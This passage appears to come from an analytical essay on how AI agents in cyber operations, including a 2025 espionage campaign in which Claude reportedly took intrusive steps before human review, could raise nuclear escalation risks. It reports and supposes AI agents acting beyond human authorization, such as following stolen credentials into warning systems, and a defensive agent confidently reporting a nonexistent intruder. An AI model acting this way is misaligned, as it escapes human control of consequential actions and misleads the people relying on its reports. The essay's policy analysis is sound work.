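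The 2025 campaign adds to this worry because methods like GTG-1002's let small teams attack many organisations at once. With more intruders, it is more likely that one will stumble into a network that matters to nuclear forces, and a government trying to identify the intruder has more suspects to consider. Joshua Wallin told Breaking Defense that using open-source tools lets a skilled attacker avoid exposing its own special software. It also leaves the victim with less evidence to connect the break-in to a particular state.

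The agent's freedom within each stage of an attack is a newer problem. Acton recommends that only a president should approve an American operation that would directly affect another country's nuclear forces or their command systems. That rule works if people know where an operation is going, but in the campaign Claude took some intrusive steps before a human reviewed its work. An agent with the same freedom in a military network could follow a stolen password from a supply office into a warning system without anyone deciding that it should. Shanahan seemed to fear this sort of mistake. Lohn also thinks that the shortcomings of AI agents could raise the risk of inadvertent escalation, or make attackers reluctant to use them.

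Defenders are likely to use AI too, and it can also make mistakes. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, expected the campaign to speed up the use of AI in cyber defence. If a defensive AI agent reported a nonexistent intruder in a launch network, it would raise the false alarm that Acton describes and attach a confident written explanation.

The campaign caused no crisis. That fits Schneider's evidence of restraint, but the campaign took place in peacetime and the known losses were data. Anthropic's logs also helped, because the company could use them to tell the world that the aim was to collect intelligence. A government that found an AI agent in its nuclear command network would have no such record if the model ran on the attacker's own computers. If China were the target and an American company held the logs, Beijing would have to decide, possibly within hours,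 whether to believe them.
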